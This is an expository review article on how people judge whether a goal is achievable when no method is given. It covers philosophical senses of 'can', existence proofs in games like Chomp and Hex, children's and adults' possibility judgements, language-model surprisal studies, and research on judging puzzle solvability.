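# How people judge whether an unspecified goal is achievable

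## What it means for a goal to be achievable when no method is given

People often have to judge whether a goal is achievable before anyone knows how to achieve it. Patients ask whether medicine will ever cure their disease, and mathematicians work on conjectures that nobody knows how to prove. A goal is unspecified when it is stated without a method, which is a sequence of actions that would bring it about. Psychologists study how people make these judgements, philosophers and logicians study what the judgements mean, and forecasters have to quantify them. The word "achievable" has several meanings, and people who disagree about whether a goal is achievable are sometimes using different ones.

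In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) describes a woman, Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. The outcome is clearly defined, since the door will be either open or shut. Maisy is capable of dialling the combination, 448-961-5237, but whether she can open the safe is less clear. Schwarz finds "no" the more natural answer, but accepts that "yes" is also true in a sense.

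### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that "it can be done" may be making any of four claims.

| The claim | In the case of the safe |
|---|---|
| The outcome is physically possible | No law of nature keeps the door shut |
| Some method exists | Some sequence of turns opens the lock |
| A given agent can find a method and carry it out by a given date | Maisy can have the door open by Friday |
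| Somebody knows a method now | The owner remembers the combination |

An outcome is physically possible if the laws of nature do not rule it out, regardless of who tries or what resources it would take. This is a weak condition that settles few practical questions. Rain may fall tonight, for example, even though nobody could make it fall. Southwood's *The feasibility issue*, a survey of work in political philosophy, gives the example of winning ten different lotteries in a single day, which is possible but nobody would call feasible.

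Saying that some method would work, without saying which, is an existence claim. Saying that a goal is feasible adds that a particular agent, with particular resources, can reach it by a particular date with a probability worth acting on. A goal can be feasible although nobody knows a method yet, because there may be time to find one. For example, Maisy might persuade the owner to tell her the number on Thursday. Knowing a method also doesn't make a goal feasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but, many would say, still knows how to ski and could teach it.

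When people say that nobody knows a method for reaching a goal, they usually mean that nobody knows one that would work with the resources available. Maisy knows she could eventually open the safe by dialing every ten-digit number in turn, but trying all ten billion at ten seconds each would take about 3,200 years, far longer than she has.

### A method that works and a method known to work

Schwarz calls the weaker sense of "can" effective and the stronger one transparent. Maisy can open the safe in the effective sense because she has the skill and opportunity to dial its combination, 448-961-5237, but not in the transparent sense, because she doesn't know the combination. Which sense people have in mind depends on the feat. For example, people who say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds do not mean that he can run exactly that time at will.

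Logicians express the difference through the order of two operators. Let φ(x) mean that x is a way of reaching the goal, and let K mean "the agent knows that". Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Knowing How*, separate two formulas:

- K∃xφ(x): the agent knows that there is a way that works.
- ∃xKφ(x): there is a way that the agent knows to work.

A person can know that there is a way to achieve a goal without knowing any particular way, although knowing a particular way implies knowing that there is one. In 1977 Robert Moore, who was working on how to represent knowledge in computers, defined "can" so that it requires knowing a particular way. As a 2003 course handout from the University at Buffalo presents this definition, an agent can bring about a result if there is a particular command that the agent knows will have that result when carried out. The handout includes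 an exercise in which students prove that a man standing at a safe can open it, given that there is a particular number he knows to be its combination.

A person can know a method without knowing every step in advance. Fervari and colleagues describe a doctor who wants to cure a patient's pain but is unsure whether the patient has an allergy. If there is no allergy, pills will work and surgery is not an option. If there is one, pills may fail but surgery is certain to succeed. A doctor who can test for the allergy knows how to cure the pain, because she can choose the treatment based on the result. Without the test, she still knows that one of the treatments would work, but not how to cure the patient.

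A person can also have a way of reaching a goal without suspecting it. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, start with a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, with nothing to show which is which. She knows that she has a strategy for reaching prosperity, but not what it is. They then construct cases in which an agent has a strategy without knowing that one exists. In their logic, an agent who does not know how to reach a goal always knows that she does not know how, so she cannot tell from this knowledge alone whether a strategy exists.

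In each of these examples the agent lacks a fact about the world, such as the combination or the presence of an allergy. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) uses the same kind of logic to describe a player who knows that she has a winning move but not which move it is. But a person can also know all the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them. The logics of Naumov and Tao and of Fervari and colleagues cannot represent this, because their agents automatically know every logical consequence of what they know. A research mathematician's situation is closer to this one than to Maisy's.

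### Proving that a method exists without finding one

The game of Chomp hides nothing from its players, and it shows how far apart the existence of a method and possession of one can be. Two players share a rectangular bar of chocolate with poison in its top right square. They take turns to pick a remaining square and eat it, along with every remaining square that is no higher and no further to the right. Whoever eats the poison loses. On any bar of more than one square the first player has a winning strategy, and the proof, which Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, present as folklore, takes four steps:

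1. The game must end, and it cannot end in a draw, so one of the two players has a strategy that wins against any play.
2. Suppose that this is the second player. Then the second player has a winning reply to every opening, including the one that removes only the bottom left square.
3. That reply consists of picking some square, X, and eating the block that X commands. The block always contains the bottom left square, so the board afterwards looks exactly as if the first player had opened with X.
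4. The first player could therefore have opened with X and left the second player in the losing position. This contradicts the supposition, so the winning strategy belongs to the first player.

The argument proves that a winning opening move exists without showing which move it is. On a square bar, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and the right-hand column, then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Nobody knows a general winning strategy for rectangular bars. A computer can find a winning move on a small bar by working backwards through every position, but a 40-by-50 bar has more than 10^25 positions.

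The mathematician John Nash had used the same idea for Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) sets out his reasoning. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as though moving second. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

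Bodwin and Grossman asked whether better mathematics could turn arguments like these into methods. They proved that finding a winning move is PSPACE-hard in two broader families of games, one containing Hex and the other Chomp. This means the task is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists expect no fast general procedure exists. The result applies to each family as a whole, and particular games may be easy. In one such game, players claim links between points, and every opening move is equivalent by symmetry, so finding a good one takes no effort.

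At the other extreme, they take any game that cannot be drawn and add a preliminary move in which the first player chooses which side to play. One side must have a winning strategy, so a winning choice exists, but to identify it the player has to solve the original game. A proof can therefore establish that a solution exists without showing how long it will take to find.

### Feasibility as the chance of success if someone tries

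For practical purposes, then, a test that only requires a method to exist is too weak, and one that requires knowing the method is too strong. Political philosophers have looked for a test in between because they need to say which reforms are open to a society that has not yet tried them. The probability that an outcome will occur is not a suitable test. As Southwood observes, Australia could easily invade Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific state, but almost certainly will not.

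Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to bring it about by trying. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, begin from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. The working paper *Feasibility* (2016) credits them with a binary test for whether something is feasible at all and a scalar test for how feasible it is. On the scalar test, an outcome is more feasible the more likely an attempt is to succeed. Defining feasibility by probability also allows for bad luck. When a good golfer misses an easy putt, the miss is a problem for the view that she can do only what she would do if she tried, but it is consistent with her having been likely to succeed.

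The account has difficulty with people who cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water full of harmless ones. If Phelps tried, he would easily save the drowning person, so the rescue is feasible on this account. But there is no prospect of his trying, and many people would say that he cannot do it. Others accept that the rescue is feasible, so the example is not decisive. It does show, however, that a forecaster can be nearly certain an attempt would succeed and still think the outcome very unlikely.

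An unspecified goal also leaves open what counts as trying. Maisy's chance is one in ten billion if she dials one number at random, but it may be quite good if she spends the week ringing the owner and getting quotes from locksmiths. When nobody has a method, most of the trying is searching for one, and any estimate of the chance of success has to allow for that.

### Splitting the estimate into three factors

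The probability of reaching an unspecified goal by a date T can be broken down as follows:

P(reached by T) = P(a method exists within the resources) × P(found by T, given that it exists) × P(carried out by T, given that it is found)

The equation is exact if the outcome comes about only through a method that somebody has found. It does not cover accidents, such as Maisy hitting the right number at random. The existence factor measures ignorance about whether there is a method within the resources, since there either is one or is not. The other two factors include the chance that anyone tries, but a judgement of feasibility in Brennan and Southwood's sense assumes that someone does.

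Suppose that two forecasters, Ana and Ben, consider the same goal.

| | Exists | Found, if it exists | Carried out, if found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

Ana and Ben would accept the same bet, but they disagree about each of the estimates behind it. Suppose someone proves, with an argument like the one for Chomp, that a method exists within the resources, but the proof doesn't make the method any easier to find or use. Ana's estimate rises only to 0.15, because her main doubt was about the search. Ben's rises to 0.30. Before the proof, Ana would have spent money on more people to look for a method, and Ben would have spent it on checking whether there was one to find.

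People can estimate numbers like these in two ways. The inside view uses the details of the case, such as how the lock is built, what tools Maisy has, and whether the owner answers the telephone. The outside view sets those details aside and starts from how similar cases turned out, such as how often locksmiths have opened safes of this type within a day. The set of similar past cases is the reference class, and the share of successes in it is the base rate. The outside view is easier to apply to the total than to the existence factor, because a past success shows that a method existed, but a past failure may mean only that nobody found one.

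### Why the wording of the goal matters

A goal that leaves the method open is at least as likely to be achieved as the same goal with a method specified, and usually a good deal more likely. If Maisy opens the safe by Friday by dialling the combination, then she has the safe open by Friday, but a drill or a locksmith would also achieve that. The logic of Fervari and colleagues contains a matching rule, which says that if reaching one goal guarantees another, anyone who knows how to reach the first also knows how to reach the second.

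A person can be certain of achieving a broad goal without being able to guarantee any of the narrower goals it covers. In an example reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that he could pick a card that was either red or black on request, but could not do the same for a red card or for a black one. Naumov and Tao describe a pair of agents who can together force the outcome "p or q" but have no strategy for p.

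Adding conditions to a goal can make it harder to achieve. Fervari and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which someone knows how to get drunk and knows how to drive, but does not therefore know how to drive when drunk. Conditions also matter for larger goals, such as ending a disease. A doctor may doubt that anyone will produce a vaccine against it, while an engineer expects clean water to end it. The two may disagree only if someone asks them whether the disease "can be beaten" without specifying a method.

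## How people decide whether an event is possible

People answer the question "can it be done?" quickly, often with little effort. They rarely work out the chances of a method existing, of finding it and of carrying it out, and they both underestimate and overestimate what is possible. Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), in *Denying the possible*, mention people who argued confidently that radio signals could not cross oceans, and inventors who tried to build perpetual motion machines.

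Psychologists have learned most about these judgements from children, who get many of them wrong. In a typical experiment the researcher describes an event and asks whether it could happen in real life. The question sets no deadline, and usually no particular person has to bring the event about, so the answers show what people think is physically possible or achievable by some method, rather than what they think is feasible.

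### Children who reject improbable events

In 2007 Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked four- to eight-year-olds about three kinds of event and compared their answers with adults' answers. Some events were ordinary, such as eating an apple or meeting a clown. Others were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple. The rest were improbable but possible, such as drinking onion juice, keeping a zebra as a pet or growing a beard down to one's toes.

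Children of every age agreed with the adults about the ordinary and impossible events. They disagreed about the improbable ones, which adults accept about as readily as ordinary events such as washing a car. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) summarise the pattern by age in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*. Four-year-olds rejected improbable events nearly as often as impossible ones, six-year-olds rejected them about half the time, and even eight-year-olds accepted them less often than adults did. This is the reverse of the popular belief that young children think almost anything can happen and learn the limits later.

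The children did understand that unlikely things happen. If a bag holds ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally know that someone who draws without looking could get the red one. But in that case they know every possible outcome in advance, whereas a child thinking about onion juice has to come up with the possibilities herself.

Other researchers have repeated the result many times, using different events and presenting them with photographs, drawings or no pictures. They have found it in China and Iran as well as in Western countries. Children also reject unfamiliar machines, such as voice changers and motion detectors. They are somewhat more willing to accept an improbable event if it happens in a faraway country, or if someone tells them that it happened. According to Goulding and colleagues, nothing researchers have tried has made children accept improbable events as often as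 ordinary ones.

Children in these experiments may have taken "could" to be about permission. "You can't go in there" usually means that going in is not allowed, and a child who says that nobody could have a pet peacock may mean only that nobody should. Pabla and colleagues tested this with 159 children aged four to seven. They asked some whether someone could have a pet peacock or eat pickle-flavoured ice cream, and asked the others whether anyone ever had. The second question is not about permission, but the answers were similar. Children mostly said yes to ordinary events and no to improbable ones, and their answers about immoral acts, such as cheating in a game, fell in between. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which children heard that somebody claimed to have done each thing and judged whether the claim could be true.

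Children may also call unlikely events impossible because they can only answer "possible" or "impossible" and have no way to say that something is very unlikely. In a study of 240 children aged five to eight and 550 adults, Khan and Starmans gave some participants the option "possible, but unlikely". With that option, people of all ages called fewer events impossible, but many of the children still called unlikely events impossible. The forced choice therefore explains only some of these answers.

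Children who say that making onion juice and walking through walls are both impossible still respond differently to improbable and impossible events. Six- to eight-year-olds can picture a person making onion juice, but struggle to picture a person turning an onion into a banana. When four-year-olds choose events for a story full of improbable events, they prefer another improbable event to an impossible one. Children and adults both take longer to answer questions about improbable events than about ordinary or impossible ones.

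### Four accounts of the judgement

Psychologists have proposed four accounts of how children reach these answers. Several could be true of the same child at once, but each suggests a different way to change a child's mind about, for example, whether cauliflower juice is possible.

| Account | What the child does | What should turn "no" into "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Tries to think how someone could come to have the juice | Learning how a juicer works |
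| Precedent | Tries to remember something similar | Hearing that people make pickle juice |
| Normative | Asks whether anyone should drink it | Learning that drinking it is normal and allowed |
| Uncertainty monitoring | Keeps the first answer unless it feels doubtful | Noticing that the first answer was a guess |

According to Shtulman and Carey's circumstances account, a child who can't think how anyone could come to have onion juice concludes that nobody could drink it. In support of this, children are more likely to say that a chef could drink onion juice than that a sailor could, and a chef might make it. In another study, parents read a book of strange events with their four- and six-year-olds. Some parents speculated about how the events might happen, for instance that a lion could be a pet if its owner tamed it as a baby. Children whose parents did this more accepted a larger number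 of improbable events afterwards, even after the researchers controlled for age. However, the researchers did not assign parents to speculate, so the parents who did may have differed in other ways.

Children can explain how something might happen and still deny that it could, which is a serious difficulty for the account. In 2017 Nancekivell and Friedman asked six- and seven-year-olds how various improbable and impossible events could come about. The children mostly gave natural causes rather than magical ones. Some said that a pet peacock or unicorn could have come from a pet shop. But the children then overwhelmingly denied that the events could happen in real life. If thinking of a way for an event to happen were enough to judge it possible, they should have said that at least the pet peacock was possible.

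The finding does not refute the account. Goulding and colleagues point out that the children may have been explaining how the event would happen in a story. Some of the explanations were also incomplete. A pet shop explains how a family got its unicorn but not how the shop got it, and a child may sense that gap.

### An elephant, a zebra and a juicer

On the precedent account, a child who wonders whether someone could have a pet zebra thinks of the pets she knows about. If none of them is much like a zebra, she says no. Goulding and Friedman tested this in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events when they are similar* on 120 children, 40 each at ages four, five and six. Each child heard six facts about people, each with a photograph showing it was true. Half the children heard improbable facts, such as a person having a pet elephant, and half heard ordinary ones, such as a person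 having a pet dog. After each fact, the experimenter asked whether a related improbable event was possible, in this case a person having a pet zebra.

A child who hears about the elephant doesn't learn how anyone would get or keep a zebra. Even so, five- and six-year-olds mostly said yes after hearing improbable facts and mostly said no after hearing ordinary ones. Four-year-olds mostly said yes either way. In other experiments, children of that age usually say that improbable events can't happen, and Goulding and Friedman had no explanation for the difference.

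They also worried that the children might be playing along, agreeing with one strange statement because the experimenter had just made another. Goulding's doctoral thesis, *Beyond causality*, reports a result that makes this less likely. Five- and six-year-olds who heard about one improbable event accepted similar improbable events, but not dissimilar ones or similar impossible ones. A child who was only playing along would probably have accepted all three kinds.

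The juicer experiment compared the effects of a mechanism and a precedent. The experimenter told children that a juicer squeezes the liquid out of whatever someone puts into it, so apples make apple juice. This explanation applies equally to cauliflowers, but it did not make the children more likely to say that a person could drink cauliflower juice. When the experimenter gave the same explanation with pickle juice as the example, more of them said yes. Children were also more likely to say yes when they heard both the mechanism and the unusual precedent than when they heard the precedent alone, although Goulding calls the evidence for this tentative. One interpretation is that the children understood how the machine worked but were unsure whether it would work on strange ingredients, and the pickle example reassured them.

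Precedent may also explain a difference between religious and secular children. Religious children were more likely to think the hero of a story was a real person when he parted mountains with a walking stick to escape his enemies. Many of them would have known the story of Moses parting the Red Sea. When researchers used magical stories that were less like religious ones, the two groups gave similar answers. A religious upbringing seems to give children particular precedents without making them more willing to believe in impossible events generally.

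These experiments show that children use a precedent an adult has just given them, but not that they search their memories for precedents unprompted. The precedent account also cannot easily explain what children say about breaking rules. In one experiment with three- to ten-year-olds, the younger children said that people could not do about half of the forbidden or unconventional things on a list that included lying to a parent and wearing pyjamas to school. Young children lie, cheat and hit, so they have precedents for some of the things they call impossible. They also know how people do these things, so the circumstances account has equal trouble explaining their answers.

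### What should not happen and what feels certain

Based on the rule-breaking results, the normative account holds that young children have not fully separated what cannot happen from what should not. On this view, they call unexpected events impossible whether the obstacle is a law of physics, a custom or a moral rule, and learn to tell these obstacles apart later. Some languages may encourage the confusion by using the same word for both, as in "you can't fly" and "you can't go in there". In a study of four- to eleven-year-olds in the United States and Nepal, children often said that someone who normally says nice things to friends could not choose to say something mean. Older American children mostly did not say this, but Nepalese children of all ages often did.

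Children reject the possibility of drinking onion juice more firmly than the possibility of lying, which is the opposite of what we would expect if disapproval were the main cause of their denials. They sometimes say that a person who drinks onion juice should be punished, but much less often than they say that drinking it is impossible. A child's view on whether an act deserves punishment also doesn't generally predict whether that child will call it impossible. The account may explain why a child's first answer to a surprising question is "no", but not why some preschoolers accept a plane with polka dots while almost all reject an alligator under the bed.

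In the fourth account, which Ronfard and colleagues proposed in 2025, people reflect on an intuition only when they feel unsure of it. Young children know few mechanisms and precedents, so their first intuition about an improbable event is usually "impossible". They are also poor at noticing their own uncertainty, so they seldom reconsider.

People answer slowly about improbable events, which fits this account because those are the events they should feel least sure about. Children's answers to brainteasers such as "What do cows drink?", where the tempting answer is "milk", also fit it. Children who resist such answers are better at separating the improbable from the impossible, even when researchers control for age. For example, they are more likely to accept garlic-flavoured ice cream as possible while rejecting lava-flavoured ice cream.

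Children's knowledge and their ability to notice uncertainty develop over the same years, and nobody has yet separated their effects on judgments of possibility. A child who knows nothing about exotic pets may be certain that nobody could own a peacock, so noticing doubt better would not help her. Another child might learn how people keep peacocks and change her answer without getting better at noticing doubt. Goulding and colleagues suggest training children to monitor their uncertainty, without teaching them new facts, to see whether their answers change.

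They think a combination of the accounts may work best. The normative account would explain why children's default answer is "no", precedents would explain why they say yes to some events and not others, and reasoning about causes would explain why they can change their minds when someone prompts them to think again.

### Adults in a hurry and adults thinking about the future

Adults make fewer of these mistakes, but some of the same influences affect their answers. Phillips and Cushman found in 2017 that adults who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but no more likely to call ordinary or improbable events impossible. In a later experiment by Acierno and colleagues, adults called immoral actions impossible more than a quarter of the time even when asked to deliberate. Some were probably using "impossible" to mean "unacceptable", as people do in conversation.

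In 2013, Shtulman and Tong studied how people judge feats that nobody can yet perform. Adults often said that a successful brain transplant or a journey across the Milky Way was possible, although neither has ever happened, just as nobody has ever walked through a brick wall. They disagreed with one another about other feats, such as teleporting an object to a distant place. Adults who considered more of these feats possible also considered more extraordinary actions morally permissible, such as eating one's own dog after a car has killed it. The normative account would explain this link, but so could a general willingness to entertain strange ideas.

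Future feats pose a problem for the circumstances account. The people who think a brain transplant is possible cannot be relying on a full description of how surgeons would do it, because nobody has one. They may have a vague idea of the steps, or they may be thinking of heart transplants. Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, investigated the second explanation. They compiled 80 events, of which 10 were ordinary, 28 improbable, 14 plausible in the future and 28 impossible. One group of American adults rated whether each event could ever happen, from 1 for "definitely no" to 5 for "definitely yes". Another group used the same scale to rate whether they had heard of the event, or one like it, happening in real life. The researchers tested 303 people but excluded many who failed checks of attention and understanding,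 leaving 56 in the first group and 64 in the second.

Averaged over people, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.92 across the 80 events, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of this correlation comes from the extreme events. Almost any theory would predict high ratings on both scales for wearing a baseball cap and low ratings on both for eating lightning for dinner. Goulding and Friedman therefore repeated the analysis without the events that people most often rated as definitely similar to something known or definitely impossible. Among the 18 ambiguous events that remained, the correlation was 0.61. This is a better test of the precedent account, but having so few events makes the estimate less precise, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.84. The correlation was similar, at 0.57, when the researchers included the participants they had originally excluded.

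A correlation between averages cannot show that any individual judges possibility by remembering precedents. Suppose that 70 of 100 people think a brain transplant is possible and 70 know of something similar. The averages match, but only 40 people might be in both groups. In that case, only 40 of the 70 people who knew of something similar would think the transplant possible, compared with all 30 who did not. Goulding and Friedman could not check for this because no participant gave both ratings.

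The direction of influence is also uncertain. People who already believe something can happen may be quicker to count other events as similar to it, or a general sense of how likely an event is may raise both ratings. Goulding and Friedman acknowledge that their five-point scale might have measured likelihood rather than possibility. An experiment like the one with the elephant and the zebra would give stronger evidence, but it is hard to run with adults, who accept most improbable events before they hear about any precedent.

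### Do people change their default as they grow up?

In Shtulman and Carey's account, young children assume that an event is impossible unless they can see how it could happen, but by adulthood people assume that it is possible unless something would prevent it. An adult can therefore accept that onion juice is possible without thinking about juicers, because no obstacle comes to mind.

People who know a way to bring the event about reach the same answer under either default, and people who know that a law of nature forbids it usually do too. People who know neither reach opposite answers depending on their default. This is normally the case when the goal is unspecified, so a person's default could determine whether she calls the goal achievable before she has considered any evidence.

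The best evidence for the change comes from the reasons people give. When asked why something could not happen, young children often just repeat that it is impossible or describe what would happen instead. One child said a person could not live without a heart because "You would die in five minutes." Older children and adults are more likely to name a fact or principle that would prevent the event. To explain why an event is possible, adults tend instead to describe conditions that would allow it.

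However, these reasons may not be the ones that produced the judgements. Research on moral judgement has found that adults' justifications poorly predict what they judge to be right or wrong, and the children who gave the pet shop explanation show that a person's reason can fail to match their verdict. When adults explain their judgements of possibility, they mention principles, precedents and circumstances.

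The precedent account does not require a change of default. On this account, adults accept more events because they have heard of more strange things, can recall them more easily, or are satisfied with a looser resemblance. The account also fits another result from Shtulman and Tong, that people usually agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few people know of a biological fact that would allow the first and prevent the second, but most know that some people have lived a little past 100, which makes 120 seem close to a known case and 200 very far from one. A defender of the changed default could reply that everyone knows bodies wear out, and that this counts as an obstacle even if nobody can say at what age it becomes insurmountable.

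The time pressure experiments give some support to the idea that the procedure changes as people grow up. If adults still began by assuming that improbable events were impossible, and then looked for a reason to think otherwise, hurrying them should produce more denials, but it does so only for immoral acts. However, adults might find a suitable precedent so quickly that a time limit makes little difference. The existing experiments do not settle the matter, and adults may well use both procedures, checking for an obstacle when they know the relevant science and looking for a similar event when they do not.

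Resemblance can mislead people when they judge a goal nobody has achieved. A brain transplant sounds like a heart transplant, and travelling across the Milky Way sounds like travelling to the Moon, but neither similarity is much help in judging how hard the new feat would be. A precedent is most informative when the earlier success overcame the same obstacle that the new goal faces.

### Impossible and inconceivable events

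Adults also distinguish among events they agree cannot happen. They think a spell to levitate a bowling ball would be harder than one to levitate a basketball, and that making a frog vanish would be harder than making it double in size. In one study, four- and five-year-olds agreed with adults on about half of the pairs of spells, including the basketball and the bowling ball, and chose at chance on the rest.

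In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) investigated whether people also recognise a category of inconceivable events, which make no sense in any world. Levitating a feather with one's mind is impossible, but a novelist could describe it, whereas levitating one with the number five is inconceivable, at least if the words are taken literally. The researchers wrote 70 phrases and gave each four endings, which they classed as probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. For chilling a drink, these were ice, snow, fire and yesterday, respectively.

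In the first experiment, 149 people sorted these descriptions into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. Another 50 people used a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to rate how likely someone was to do each thing.

| Kind of event | Share of answers matching the researchers' category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
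| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they called 24% of the impossible events nonsense and 16% of the inconceivable ones impossible. Their likelihood ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly. This counts against the simple theory that people estimate how likely an event is and call it improbable, impossible or nonsensical depending on which thresholds the estimate falls below. If they did, the ratings should have differed.

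Hu and colleagues describe two ways the distinction might work. It may be a difference in kind, as when a computer program asked for the square root of the word "dog" rejects the input as the wrong type instead of calculating a very small answer. Or it may be a difference of degree, with inconceivable events further down a single scale. The ratings favour a difference in kind, but not conclusively. An unmarked slider leaves little room near the bottom, and people who put two events at almost the same point might still agree on which was less likely if asked to rank them.

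The researchers then measured the surprisal of the same endings in language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of an ending's probability given the words before it, so less expected endings have higher surprisal. In all five neural models, from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word frequency does not explain this order, since the inconceivable endings were the most common of the four kinds in ordinary text. A simpler model based on counts of word sequences did not separate the four kinds.

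The statistics of language therefore contain enough information to separate impossible from inconceivable events, but this does not mean people use it. The neural models gave widely varying probabilities to events that people rated uniformly close to zero. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found that language models' internal activity often distinguishes the categories better than the probabilities do. They averaged the differences in activity between matched sentences, such as a probable one and an impossible one, and used the result to classify new pairs. In models with at least two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), this worked as well as comparing the sentences' probabilities, and sometimes much better.

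Hu and colleagues also tracked the language model OLMo through its training. It began to distinguish impossible from inconceivable endings before improbable from impossible ones. Shtulman and Carey likewise found that children are late to separate the improbable from the impossible. Hu and colleagues do not claim that children learn as language models do, but they propose testing whether children also distinguish the impossible from the inconceivable first.

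## How people judge whether a problem can be solved before they solve it

People's estimate of whether a problem can be solved affects whether they start work on it and how long they keep going, whereas the answers in the experiments on possible and impossible events had no consequences for the participants. Psychologists call this estimate a judgement of solvability and study it with small puzzles, only some of which have a solution. They compare what people say after a glance at a puzzle with what happens when they try to solve it.

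### Before starting and after giving up

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017), a review of research on how people monitor their own thinking, describes two judgements of solvability. Both are estimates of the probability that a problem can be solved. People make the initial judgement after only a brief look at the problem, and the final judgement after they have failed to solve it and given up, when they may still think it has a solution.

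According to Ackerman and Thompson, the initial judgement controls whether a person tries the problem, asks for help or leaves it alone. People are reluctant to put effort into tasks they expect to fail at, so they miss problems they could have solved if they underestimate their chances, and waste time if they overestimate them. Once they have started, how long they continue depends partly on their confidence in the ideas they have. The final judgement affects what they do if they fail. The two researchers imagine an engineer who has worked on a design for several days and cannot meet all her client's demands. If she thinks somebody else could, she can ask for help. Otherwise she has to tell the client to drop some of the requirements.

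"Solvable" in these definitions can mean solvable by the person herself or by anyone. In 2017 Ackerman and Beller asked people both questions about word puzzles, and people could not tell the solvable puzzles from the unsolvable ones with either wording.

### Matrices with the figures moved

A Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of figures that follow rules along the rows and columns. The bottom right figure is missing, and the solver picks it from eight options. In *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems*, Lauterman and Ackerman (2019) made unsolvable versions of thirty matrices by switching the positions of some figures, which broke the rules but kept the same figures. Each participant saw fifteen matrices intact and the other fifteen scrambled.

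Participants first saw each matrix for up to four seconds, without the answer options, and judged whether it was solvable. They took about two seconds on average. They then worked through all the matrices with no time limit, and could answer "unsolvable".

People spent more time on matrices that they had quickly judged solvable, and were more likely to end up treating them as solvable, whether or not a solution existed. They were also more confident in their final answers to these matrices, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for each matrix's difficulty.

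The quick judgements were a poor guide to whether the rules were intact. People tended to call a matrix solvable if the original was easy and unsolvable if the original was hard, even when they were looking at the scrambled version. They could tell intact from scrambled matrices when the researchers had moved two figures, but not consistently when the researchers had moved four, even though more damage should be easier to notice. In a later study, people could tell them apart with four figures moved, so the earlier difference between two and four may have been due to chance.

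### Combining a stated share with a first impression

In that later study, *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), Lauterman and Ackerman told one group of students that a third of the matrices were solvable and another group that two-thirds were. Half were actually solvable for everyone. They compared these groups with students from the first study, who had heard the correct figure. After exclusions, there were 95 students in all.

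A separate group of people looked at whole matrices and rated how easy the figures in each were to name, from 1 to 7. Squares and circles, for example, are easier to name than irregular squiggles. Because a scrambled matrix contained the same figures as the original, the ratings gave no information about whether it was solvable.

All three factors affected the quick judgements. The table converts the study's regression results into changes in the odds that a student called a matrix solvable.

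| Difference | Odds of answering "solvable" multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The matrix was solvable rather than unsolvable | 1.4 |
| The student expected two-thirds rather than one-third to be solvable | 1.8 |
| The figures were one point easier to name | 1.5 |

The average ratings ranged from 2.2 to 6.0, so the odds were about five times as high for the most nameable matrix as for the least nameable. This effect was much larger than that of solvability.

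To find out whether the stated share changed what people noticed or only how they answered, the researchers used signal detection theory. Let H be the share of solvable matrices that a person calls solvable, F the share of unsolvable ones that she calls solvable, and z the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. Then:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well she tells the two kinds apart.
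- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 measures how much evidence she needs before she says "solvable".

Students who were told to expect more solvable matrices had a lower c, but d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. A hypothetical student who says "solvable" to 55% of the solvable matrices and 45% of the unsolvable ones has a d′ of about 0.25 and a c of zero. If she starts saying it to 65% and 55%, her d′ hardly changes but her c falls to about −0.26.

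Students who wanted to be right as often as possible should have relied on the stated share far more. If the person with 55% and 45% in the earlier example believes that two-thirds of the matrices are solvable, the odds before she looks at one are 2 to 1 in favour. A matrix that strikes her as unsolvable lowers them only to 2 × 45/55, or about 1.6 to 1, which still leaves a 62% chance that it is solvable. With impressions this weak, she would be right most often if she called every matrix solvable. The students did not do this, but the researchers had asked them to go by gut feeling, and giving the same answer every time would have meant ignoring that request.

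Working on the matrices made people much more accurate. In the second phase, the odds that a student treated a matrix as solvable were about 16 times higher if it really was. But those odds were also about three times higher among students who had been told that two-thirds of the matrices were solvable than among those told one-third. The students told two-thirds were also less confident when they answered "unsolvable". The students got no feedback that could have corrected the false figure, and its effect on their quick judgements did not fade over the thirty matrices.

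### When the cues mislead

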